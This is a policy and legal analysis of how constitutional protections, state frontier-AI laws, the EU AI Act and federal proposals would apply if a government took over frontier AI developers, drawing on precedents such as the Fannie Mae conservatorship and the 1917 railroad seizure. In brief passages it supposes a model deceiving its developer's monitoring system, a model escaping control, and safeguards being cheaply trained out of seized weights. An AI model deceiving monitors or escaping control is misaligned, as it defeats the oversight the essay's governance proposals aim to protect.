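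Temporary government control leaves a wider gap in constitutional protection. In *Lebron*, the Court distinguished Amtrak from the freight railway Conrail, where federal control of the board was due to end once the company had repaid enough of its debt. In *Herron v. Fannie Mae* (2017), an appeals court relied on this distinction to hold that the mortgage company Fannie Mae was not a government actor, although it had been in conservatorship for almost nine years with no fixed end date. If judges applied the same reasoning to an AI company, an official could exercise all its directors' powers for a decade without its users gaining any additional constitutional protection.

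A government laboratory has constitutional duties from the start, but they may be narrower than people expect. Private contractors run most of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, so a court might have to determine who made a particular decision. Someone who types a message into a government chatbot has arguably given it to the government voluntarily, which weakens any claim that reading it was an unconstitutional search. Courts also let governments express their own opinions, so even if a user could stop a public laboratory from banning critics of the president, they might not be able to stop its chatbot from praising him.

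### Getting a court to enforce the limits

A government agency can avoid some constitutional limits on collecting data by buying the data from private companies. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of a customer's location records. Government lawyers have argued that buying such records from a data broker is different, because the broker sells them willingly and other customers can buy them too. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to restrict these purchases, but it didn't become law. Frontier models make such data more useful because they can combine a person's movements, spending and posts at low cost.

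A secret programme can also leave people without standing to sue, because they can't show that it affected them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that allowed surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. They often spoke to the kind of people the government was likely to target. The Court ruled against them, five to four, because the harm they feared wasn't "certainly impending". The majority considered it speculative that the government would target their contacts, use this law to do it, get a court's approval, succeed in intercepting the contacts' messages, and pick up the plaintiffs' own conversations. The Court also held that the money they had spent travelling to speak to people in person, to avoid surveillance, didn't give them standing.

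The government's lawyers had assured the Court that people could still challenge the law, because prosecutors would tell defendants when they used evidence from this surveillance. It later emerged that prosecutors had not been doing so.

If a model secretly put someone on a list of opponents, that person might be in a worse position, because the only sign might be an unexplained tax audit or a rejected job application.

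Even plaintiffs who can prove an injury may not get the evidence they need, because the state secrets privilege lets the government withhold information that would endanger national security if disclosed. In the leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in an Air Force plane crash asked for the accident report. The Court let the government keep the report secret without any judge reading it. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and revealed little about the secret equipment on board. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), a case about alleged spying on mosques in California, the Court unanimously held that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act did not displace the privilege.

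A developer may be the only outsider that knows what the government is doing with the developer's model, but it may be barred from disclosing it. McMullan and Frazier cite *Twitter v. Garland* (2023), in which an appeals court upheld limits on what Twitter could publish about the government's demands for its users' data.

The remedies are also weak. A statute lets people sue state and local officials for damages for violating constitutional rights, but Congress never passed an equivalent for federal officials. The Supreme Court has almost stopped allowing new kinds of damages claims against federal officials, and in *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001) it rejected one against a company that ran a halfway house for the federal prison system. An AI company could therefore count as a state actor and still pay nothing to the people it helped a federal agency spy on. Courts can order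 the conduct to stop, but since *Trump v. CASA* (2025) such an order generally protects only the people who sued, unless they bring a class action.

### Immunity and the power to dismiss

Criminal law is a weak check on a president's official acts. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, at least presumptive immunity for other official acts, and none for unofficial acts. Courts may not consider the president's motives when deciding whether an act was official. The Court also held that a president's discussions with the Justice Department about investigations are absolutely immune. A president who told the department to investigate opponents identified by an AI model would therefore have a strong defence, even if the real purpose was to stay in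 office.

This immunity doesn't cover subordinates, and courts can still order them to stop, as they did when Truman's commerce secretary seized the steel mills. An official who receives a criminal order has to weigh the president's promise of a pardon against the chance of going to prison under a later administration. If AI does the subordinates' work, fewer people will face that choice, and prosecutors won't be able to charge either the president, who would be immune, or the model.

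Watchdogs inside the executive branch have also become easier to remove. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress can't prevent a president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, overruling a 1935 precedent that had protected such officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will. Also on 29 June, the Court upheld protections for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI regulator would lack.

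The ruling affects several proposals for public control of AI. According to Columbia Gorge News, for example, Sanders's fund would have a seven-member independent commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. If the president can also dismiss its members, the White House could end up directing half the votes in the largest AI companies. The government could argue that voting shares is also executive power, though the Court defined that power mainly in terms of enforcing laws against private parties.

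Congress can still require Senate approval for appointments, a minimum number of members for a decision, or a supermajority vote. These rules are most useful when an action needs the board's approval. Suppose an AI safety board has five seats and four members must approve each training run. If the president dismisses two opponents, the remaining three can't approve anything, and the Senate can hold up replacements. If the board instead needs four votes to halt a run, dismissing two members guarantees that the run continues. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes the better arrangement, a civilian board that must approve each major step by supermajority, although a president whose party controls the Senate could eventually fill the seats with allies.

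Inspectors general were vulnerable even before *Slaughter*. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before dismissing one. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without meeting these requirements. A federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful that September but declined to reinstate the inspectors, partly because the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again.

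### Proposals to bind developers directly

Some scholars think the state action doctrine leaves private power too free. In *AI Systems as State Actors* (2019), Crawford and Schultz examine companies that sell governments software for setting welfare benefits or assessing criminal defendants. When people challenged the results, many state governments replied that they couldn't explain a system they had bought. Crawford and Schultz argue that courts should hold a vendor to constitutional standards when it supplies the reasoning behind a government decision, rather than a tool like a word processor. *Halleck* makes this difficult, because a government contract alone doesn't make a company a state actor. Still, a company that faced liability for an agency's list of suspects would have a reason to find out how the agency made it.

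In *Is the State Action Doctrine Our Law?*, Athanasiou argues that courts ask which bodies count as the state without first asking which bodies the Constitution constrains, a question to which "only the state" is just one possible answer. The American Constitution Society's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* criticises the ruling of that name for putting property interests ahead of speech. Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks the model to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request, but the company acknowledges that the document doesn't cover some specialised models. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, concludes that a company's own principles can't restrain a state. Abiri wants public institutions, rather than companies, to govern AI, and suggests letting the public help draft the principles that govern it.

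Other countries bind private parties to constitutional rights more directly. South Africa's constitution applies its bill of rights to people and companies where the nature of the right makes that suitable. German judges interpret private law in the light of constitutional rights, and in 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice required Facebook to tell users before suspending their accounts, explain why and let them respond. In the United States, Catherine Jackson sought similar protections from her electricity company and lost. Germany's Constitutional Court also treated shareholding differently from *Lebron* when it ruled in 2011 that the company running Frankfurt airport had to respect fundamental rights because public bodies owned more than half of it.

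The main objection to following these examples in the United States is that a company that counts as the state could lose its rights against the state. The majority in *Halleck* warned that a broader doctrine would expand government control and restrict private enterprise. *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* (Calvert, 2026) recounts how two courts had disagreed by April 2026 about Anthropic's claim that officials punished it for its opinions. That claim depends on the company being a private speaker. If judges treated all large developers as part of the government, a president could more easily tell them what to say, and fewer independent parties would be able to refuse.

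This objection is strong against treating developers as state actors in everything they do. It is much weaker against Crawford and Schultz's rule, which would apply only when a vendor's system shapes a government decision. A private doctor who treats prisoners already has constitutional duties in the prison but not in an ordinary clinic, and an AI company could be in the same position.

Legislators can also impose duties on private developers without changing the state action doctrine. Huhn, writing in the *Hofstra Law Review*, defends the doctrine because it leaves the public free to decide democratically which principles should bind private parties. Congress could give users a right to notice before a developer closes their accounts, and a right to sue for damages. The developer would keep its own constitutional rights, which would limit what Congress could require. McMullan and Frazier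 expect courts to allow a law that makes developers publish the values they train into their models, but to strike down one that makes them label a model "unbiased" or "patriotic".

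## AI statutes and independent audits

Three states have passed laws that impose duties on frontier AI developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Most of these duties would end if the federal government took over a developer, because the laws impose them on the private company that trained the model.

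### Whom the state laws cover

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model). Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the three laws cover any developer whose models people can use in those states, which includes practically every major developer in the world.

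California's AI statute doesn't define "person". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, defines it with a list that includes individuals, companies and partnerships and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version of SB 315, has almost the same list. Neither definition covers a federal laboratory. The revenue test might exclude one anyway, since a laboratory funded by Congress may have no revenue. New York also exempts one of its own public projects, the Empire AI computing consortium.

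The laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or violent crime, or a model escaping control. Using a model to compile lists of political opponents doesn't qualify, whoever does it. All three laws exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the final Illinois act contains this exclusion. A company that supplies the army must still publish a plan, but the plan needn't cover what the army lawfully does with the model.

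### Why a state can't regulate a federal laboratory

A state that deleted the word "nongovernmental" would gain very little. Since *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court has read the supremacy of federal law under the Constitution as barring states from taxing or regulating the federal government's own operations. In 1920 it overturned the conviction of a post office driver who had carried mail through Maryland without a state driving licence. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), the Court repeated that a federally owned facility doing federal work is shielded from direct state regulation even when a private company operates it.

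Congress can waive this protection, but it has to do so clearly. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that Ohio couldn't collect certain fines from the Department of Energy over pollution at a uranium plant, because Congress hadn't plainly allowed them. That same year, Congress passed a law letting states fine federal facilities for hazardous waste violations. It could also waive the protection for AI incident reports or audits.

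Secrecy would probably limit such a waiver. The hazardous waste law lets the president exempt a federal facility for a year at a time if this is in the country's "paramount interest". After former workers at the secret Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, sued over toxic smoke from burning waste, President Clinton used this power in 1995 to keep information about the base's waste classified. His successors renewed the exemption.

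### When control moves

If a private developer discovers that its model has been deceiving the company's monitoring system in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, the developer must report this within 72 hours in New York and Illinois and within 15 days in California.

If the model runs on a classified network, the federal contract may forbid the company from reporting to a state agency. California's SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a developer and a federal body. A company and a federal agency could therefore suspend the California duty by contract, without approval from Congress or California. New York's act has no such clause, so the company would have to persuade a court that federal law overrides the duty. If the federal government owns the laboratory outright, there is no reporting duty for a state to enforce.

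The duties would return slowly after a sale to a new company. Suppose the government trains a model and sells it in March 2031 to investors who form a company to buy it. The company hasn't trained anything, so it may not be a frontier developer until it fine-tunes the model. It can't be a large frontier developer before January 2032, because the revenue test uses the previous calendar year's revenue. Illinois's audits would begin 90 days after that, about 13 months after the sale. If Google bought the model instead, its existing revenue would count from the first day.

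New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement of who owns them and to renew it when ownership of a model changes. A privately held developer must name everyone with a stake of 5 per cent or more, but a publicly traded one must name only holders of at least half. The statement would therefore show a government's 5 per cent stake in a private company but not in Anthropic, which is now publicly traded. A golden share would appear only if it came with a large enough holding. An agency could copy a model's weights under a licence without changing who owns the model, so the copying alone wouldn't require a new filing.

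### The Illinois audits

Illinois requires independent audits of whether large AI developers keep their promises. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

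Under the engrossed bill, the developer hires an outside auditor with frontier safety expertise each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, although the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. In the report, the auditor must explain any material departure from the act's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer publishes a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report and must keep the full version for as long as the model is in use plus five years.

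The Illinois bill still lets the company choose its auditor and doesn't stop it from switching to a more agreeable one the following year. This gives an auditor who wants to be rehired a reason to be lenient. Publicly traded American companies must tell investors when they replace their financial auditor and disclose recent disagreements, but the bill has no equivalent rule for AI auditors.

The audit is also limited in scope. Akerman, another law firm, compares SB 315 to securities law, because the state makes companies disclose their practices without judging which models are acceptable. An auditor could certify that a company had fully followed its plan even if its chief executive was using the model to prepare a political takeover, as long as the plan didn't cover such conduct and nobody had lied to the auditor.

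Only the state attorney general can seek the main penalties. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million in all three states. At the revenue rate reported in May 2026, Anthropic earned that much in about 11 minutes. Bad publicity would probably concern the company more than the fine, but a state-owned project would have fewer customers and investors to lose.

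### The European exclusion

The EU AI Act defines a provider as a "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that develops a system or model and puts it on the market or into service. A ministry that released a general-purpose model to the public would therefore have much the same duties as a company. For the most capable models, these duties include testing for systemic risks, reducing them, protecting the weights and reporting serious incidents.

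The Act doesn't apply to AI systems put on the market or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a company or a government is responsible. A state takeover therefore wouldn't by itself remove the Act's duties, but a privately owned system that served only an intelligence agency would be exempt. If someone later used that system for ordinary policing or civilian work, the Act would apply.

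Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells one model to both hospitals and an army keeps its duties for the general model, even though the army's system is outside the Act. A government could avoid those duties by training a separate model for security work. That would be expensive for a small country but much less so for a state that had just taken over a frontier laboratory.

The European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. The provider doesn't choose these experts and can't dismiss them, so they are more independent than the Illinois auditors. They still couldn't evaluate an American government project that served only American agencies, because it would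 have no business in Europe.

### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

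Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors will therefore start work a month before the standards are due, and may have to begin with each company's existing rules. It also matters whether outsiders can read the standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president on 9 September to publish the rules for the voluntary model reviews.

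A company that withdrew from the accord would not break any law. Investors might sue if it had misled them, and officials might treat it less favorably on contracts and export rules. State law could make the accord's commitments partly enforceable. If a company included them in the risk plan that SB 53 requires, California's attorney general could seek a penalty if it ignored them. The company could still remove them, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

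If the White House abandoned the accord, the companies couldn't sue to make it continue. They might keep their auditors to reassure customers, or all drop them to save money. The accord also doesn't protect the companies from officials or cover a laboratory that the government runs. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding.

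### Three proposals in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals would not override stronger state laws, and none had passed.

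| Proposal | Who inspects | Who can block a model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Government evaluation through the new regulator | The government, if it judges the model dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government evaluation before release | The government, by withholding approval | A developer can't release an advanced model without approval |
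| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside companies | The government, which could also limit how fast capabilities grow | Developers are liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties |

The MONITOR Act restrains a company's chief executive the most, because a model stays unreleased if officials do nothing. It also gives a president the most room for favouritism. The SAFE AI Act would place evaluators inside the company, where they would be better able to notice misuse before release, but most of the bill's measures would not start for 18 months.

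None of the three would bind a federal project unless the final text clearly said so. Courts presume that "person" in a federal statute doesn't include the government. In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court relied on this presumption to bar a federal agency from using a patent procedure open to any "person". The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would also need a clause allowing suits against the United States, because people can sue it for damages only where Congress has allowed it.

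Even with clear wording, one part of the executive branch would be inspecting another. Congress has arranged this before, with some success, when it required the Department of Energy to get a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. When the department tried to withdraw its application in 2010, a licensing board refused, and a court later ordered the commission to resume its review. A regulator inside the Commerce Department would be less independent than the commission, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* a president can probably dismiss the members of a separate commission too.

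### Limits on military use

Unlike the state AI laws, the annual defence authorisation acts impose duties on the Department of War, so those duties apply whether the department rents a model from a company or owns one.

Most of these duties are modest. The act for fiscal year 2024 requires the department to tell Congress within 30 days if it changes its directive on autonomous weapons. That directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department wrote it and can change it. The act for 2025 requires yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons until 2029. It also includes a statement of policy, with no penalty attached, that AI shouldn't weaken the principle that a human must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

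None of these provisions limits domestic surveillance, so only the general limits on the state apply to it. They also do not cover civilian departments, so a president who wanted fewer reports could put an AI project in one of those departments.

### Duties that could outlast an owner

Four features would help a duty survive a change of control:

- It is in a statute, so the company and the agency can't cancel it by agreement.
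- It applies to anyone who trains or runs a sufficiently powerful model, and it expressly includes public bodies.
- More than one body can enforce it, and they don't all answer to the same person.
- The party under audit can't choose or dismiss the auditor.

The state laws have the first feature, with an exception in California for federal contracts. They only partly have the third, because the three attorneys general who can each act against a private company cannot act against a federal laboratory. The White House accord has none of the four features. The EU AI Act comes closest to having all of them, except in the military and security uses where concentrated power is most dangerous.

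Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that regulators should supervise the company as a whole rather than attach duties to the activity. Developers update their models almost weekly, and thresholds based on training computation missed the first reasoning models, which were plainly at the frontier. Supervising the company would also cover its internal models and research practices. These are good reasons not to rely on a computation threshold alone. But a law that covers whole organisations can also include government departments.

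Ball's own proposal would work poorly if the government took over frontier AI development. Developers could volunteer to be checked by private certifiers, which the government would authorise and oversee, and in return they would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A federal laboratory already has broad immunity from lawsuits, so it would have little reason to join.

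Belfield would regulate computing power itself. Large data centres would report how they use their chips, and auditors might check these reports by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor would learn this without seeing the data. The same test would work in a government data centre if the government admitted the auditors. Belfield's proposed international agency could supply inspectors whom no single government could dismiss, though a government could still refuse to let them in.

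The United States already has an auditor that the president can't dismiss. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, serves a 15-year term that only Congress can end early. The Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that the office's head can't exercise executive power because Congress controls removal. The office could inspect a federal AI project and report to Congress, but it couldn't order the project to stop. It might also have trouble getting access. In 2002, a judge dismissed its head's lawsuit against Vice President Cheney for records of an energy task force. A workable law would probably combine this kind of auditor with a court that could issue orders, and would specify in advance who holds the necessary security clearances.

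Rules trained into a model are the only safeguard that moves with it. If a company trains a model to refuse to spy on political opponents, a government that seizes the weights gets a model that still refuses. But whoever holds the weights can retrain them, and Ball notes that removing a model's safeguards this way often takes very little computing power. The rules would still delay misuse for a while, and someone would have to order and carry out the retraining, which might leave witnesses or records. The rules protect people better when the user accesses the model through the company's servers without holding the weights.

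### Repeal

A president with a loyal majority in both chambers could probably get Congress to repeal any of these duties. A single act of Congress could also override all three state laws. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, summarises a White House proposal for this in *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), though Congress hasn't enacted it.

Repealing a statute is still harder than changing a contract. It takes a public vote in both chambers and usually 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. In July 2025 senators voted 99–1 to remove a provision from a budget bill that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years, even though the White House wanted fewer state rules and its party controlled the Senate. A chief executive who seized control of a company, or a general who seized control of a project, would be even less able to change the statute.

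A president is more likely to leave a law in place and not enforce it. In 2024 Congress passed a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app's American business. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it and extended the delay several times that year, without asking Congress to amend it. A president could do the same with an AI law that only the Justice Department could enforce.

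The most helpful safeguard in AI statutes is having several enforcers. A president can't order the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois to drop a case, and the European Commission doesn't answer to Congress. California may let companies satisfy its incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard, but it must withdraw that option if the standard no longer qualifies. If the federal government weakened the standard that far, companies would have to follow the state rules again without a new vote by the California legislature. These safeguards offer real protection when the developer is a private company, but extending them to a federal laboratory would require Congress to consent while it was still willing to restrain the president.

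## Past state takeovers and returns to private ownership

Since 1917 Congress has let the federal government take control of several industries through wartime seizure, state monopoly, conservatorship and the creation of new companies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 open research questions, including what AI policymakers can learn from existing public-private partnerships in national security technology. Earlier takeovers of mortgage companies, railroads and nuclear plants give a partial answer. In each case, researchers can find out what happened to the directors, the staff's rights, the records and outside oversight, and which of these were restored if private owners returned.

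### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 to the present

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders and sell mortgage-backed securities to investors. Congress chartered both companies, but private shareholders own them. According to the Supreme Court's *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the two companies accounted for almost half of the American mortgage market by 2007, and in 2008 they lost more than they had earned in the previous 37 years combined. That July, Congress created a regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), and gave it the power to become their conservator, which it did less than two months later.

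The conservatorship clause in the U.S. Code's *Authority over critically undercapitalized regulated entities* lets the Federal Housing Finance Agency take control of a company it regulates without a sale, a shareholder vote or a court order. Once appointed conservator, the agency "immediately" succeeds to all the powers of the company and of its stockholders, officers and directors, and gets title to any company records held by others. One of the twelve grounds for appointment is the board's consent, and directors who consent in good faith are not liable to shareholders for doing so. The boards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both consented in September 2008, under heavy pressure from the Treasury.

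Under the same law, no other federal agency and no state may supervise how the conservator uses its powers. A similar clause for AI companies could block oversight by the state attorneys general who now enforce OpenAI's undertakings.

Both companies still have boards. But according to Fannie Mae's *2025 Form 10-K*, the conservator elects the company's directors, who owe their duties of care and loyalty only to the conservator. The conservator has also suspended shareholder meetings and can withdraw the board's authority at any time. A director who voted against the conservator for the company's sake would arguably breach a duty.

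The courts have given shareholders little help. In 2012 the FHFA and the Treasury agreed that the companies would hand over nearly all their profits. The companies paid about $200 billion between 2013 and 2016, at least $124 billion more than they would have owed under the old terms. Shareholders sued, and in *Collins* the Supreme Court dismissed their claim that the agency had exceeded its powers. The statute lets the FHFA, as conservator, act in the interests of the company "or the Agency", so it could choose a deal that helped the public at the company's expense. In 2023 a jury awarded shareholders $612 million for breach of implied terms in their contracts, but the award gave them no say in how the companies were run.

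In *Collins*, the Court also removed a check on the president by striking down Congress's rule that presidents could dismiss the FHFA's director only for cause. The agency funds itself by charging the companies it regulates, so Congress can't restrain it through the annual budget either.

Staff and contractors could be left without the protections of either public or private employment. In *Herron* (D.C. Circuit, 2017), a contractor alleged that Fannie Mae had ended her work because she disclosed gross waste in government housing programmes it was running. The court rejected her constitutional claim and refused to make an exception for her to the rule that private employers can dismiss people at will (Justia, *Herron v. Fannie Mae*, 2017). The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fannie Mae Is Not a Government Actor for Constitutional Purposes* doubts the constitutional ruling and sees no difference between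 temporary and permanent government control.

Another appeals court heard a complaint from Rhode Island homeowners that Fannie Mae had foreclosed on them without going to court, in a case described by Lynch (2021), the judge who wrote the opinion. WBK Firm's *1st Circuit Holds Fannie and Freddie Are Not Government Actors* reports that this court went further, holding that even the FHFA, a federal agency, didn't count as a government actor for such claims while acting as conservator.

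The takeover didn't give the public access to the companies' records. In *Judicial Watch v. FHFA* (2011), a campaign group requested Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's records of political contributions under the Freedom of Information Act. The FHFA had legal control of the documents, but the court held that they weren't agency records because nobody at the agency had read or used them. The two companies still file annual reports for investors under securities law, as they did before the takeover.

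### The 2025 dismissals

The weakness of the remaining checks on the conservatorship of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac became much more obvious in March 2025, when Bill Pulte, President Trump's new FHFA director, made himself chairman of both companies. For years before that, the conservatorship had looked like a dispute about money.

*‘Very problematic’ disclosure of ‘confidential competitive’ data between Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac* (Slodysko, 2025) draws on emails from October 2025. Fannie Mae's head of marketing, acting for Pulte, had sent the company's confidential pricing data to Freddie Mac, a direct competitor. Fannie Mae's top lawyer warned that the information should "never be shared". Within days the lawyer, the chief executive and the mortgage executive who had first objected were out of their jobs, as were ethics officials who had been investigating Pulte and his allies.

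The *Wall Street Journal* reported that some of those officials had been investigating whether Pulte improperly obtained the mortgage records of Letitia James, New York's attorney general and a prominent opponent of Trump. Pulte had referred James to the Justice Department, which charged her with bank fraud. She denied the charges, and a judge dismissed them that November. Inman's *Fannie Mae Guts Ethics And Internal Investigations Unit* (2025) quotes Pulte calling the cuts "a standard business layoff of over 62 people".

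The investigators had passed their concerns to the FHFA's acting inspector general, and the matter went from there to federal prosecutors in Virginia, according to Compliance Week's *Compliance concerns surface at Fannie Mae following internal probe*. Soon afterwards, the acting inspector general was reportedly ousted, leaving the agency without an inspector general (Inman's *There's No Waste, Fraud and Abuse Chief* (2025)). Robert Garcia, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, demanded the agency's records (House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Member Robert Garcia Demands Answers* (2025)), but the minority party in the House can't issue subpoenas by itself.

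Parts of this account rest on anonymous sources, and whether Pulte broke any law is unproven. The order of events is still worrying for anyone designing a conservatorship for AI companies. Pulte chaired the company whose staff were investigating him. Chatbot conversations would reveal much more about a political opponent than a mortgage file does.

### Why the companies have not returned

The conservatorship was meant to repair the companies, but it has no end date, and neither the FHFA nor the companies may seek to end it without the Treasury's consent. Fannie Mae earned $14.4 billion in 2025 but ended the year $215 billion short of the capital it would need outside conservatorship, partly because the capital rules don't count the Treasury's special stock. By then Fannie Mae had paid the Treasury $181.4 billion in dividends on $119.8 billion of support. The Treasury can buy 79.9 per cent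 of the common stock for almost nothing until September 2028.

Trump's officials talked about a public offering of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2026. In June, Pulte took on an additional role as spy chief, which analysts expected to cause more delay (Martinez, 2026, *Fannie, Freddie shares dip as Pulte's added role raises questions*). In October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put off the question of ownership to "the next year, the year after" (Mueller, 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). A month later, *How the push to privatization fell apart at Fannie Mae and Freddie* (Pascus, 2026) treated the effort as over. After 18 years, the companies have still not returned to private ownership.

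### The railroads, 1917 to 1920

In the winter of 1917, freight cars bound for Atlantic ports jammed the eastern railroads and held up the army's supplies. On 28 December, President Wilson took over most of the country's railroads. A 1916 army funding law let the president take control of transport in wartime, so Wilson had the statutory authority that Truman lacked when he seized the steel mills in 1952. Wilson put his treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge of a new Railroad Administration.

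The railroad companies kept their shareholders and boards. Under the Federal Control Act of March 1918, the government paid them rent based on their average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The boards collected the rent and managed the companies' finances, but they no longer ran trains. In May McAdoo relieved the railroads' presidents of their operating duties and appointed a federal manager for each line. Many of these managers had been running the same railroad until then, but they now had to cut their official ties with the company and answer only to the government.

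Outside oversight weakened. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railroad regulator, had been able to suspend a rate increase while it investigated. It could still hear complaints about the president's rates but could no longer stop those rates from taking effect. When North Dakota tried to enforce its own limits on local fares and freight charges, the Supreme Court ruled in 1919 that the president's rates overrode them.

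Private lawsuits also faced obstacles. In *Missouri Pacific Railroad v. Ault* (1921), a dismissed worker sought the penalty that Arkansas law imposed on railroads for paying final wages late. The Supreme Court held that the company wasn't responsible for what the government had done with its railroad, and that the government hadn't agreed to pay state penalties. Neither had to pay the penalty, even though Arkansas's law remained in force.

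Railroad workers benefited from federal control. McAdoo forbade managers to discriminate against union members, raised wages, and set up boards with equal numbers of union and management representatives to settle grievances. He needed nearly two million people to keep the trains moving during a war. Union leaders liked the arrangement enough to campaign for permanent public ownership.

Congress had promised to return the railroads within 21 months of the ratification of a peace treaty. The Senate never ratified the Treaty of Versailles, so the 21 months had not begun when the owners got their railroads back on 1 March 1920. The owners got them back because they, Congress and Wilson all wanted it. McAdoo had asked for five more years of federal control and been turned down. A law on AI takeovers that tied the return to the end of an emergency would have the same defect, because the deadline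 would depend on an event that might never be made official. A president who wanted to keep control would also have less reason than Wilson did to give it up before the law required it.

The Transportation Act of 1920 returned the railroads to their owners and strengthened their regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). The ICC could now set minimum rates and decide whether a railroad could issue new securities, merge or abandon a line. States recovered their authority over local rates, although the ICC could override rates that discriminated against interstate trade.

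The workers lost most of what they had gained. The 1920 act created a Railroad Labor Board to settle disputes but gave it no real power to enforce its decisions. In 1921 the board ended the national agreements between unions and the Railroad Administration. It then approved wage cuts. About 400,000 repair-shop workers went on strike in 1922 and lost. McAdoo's protections had come from administrative orders and agreements, so they were easy to undo once he and his successor were gone.

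### Atomic energy, 1946 to 1954

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a state monopoly before there was a private industry to take over. It transferred ownership of the nation's bomb factories and laboratories from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), whose five members the president nominated and the Senate confirmed. The act also gave the AEC ownership of all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction.

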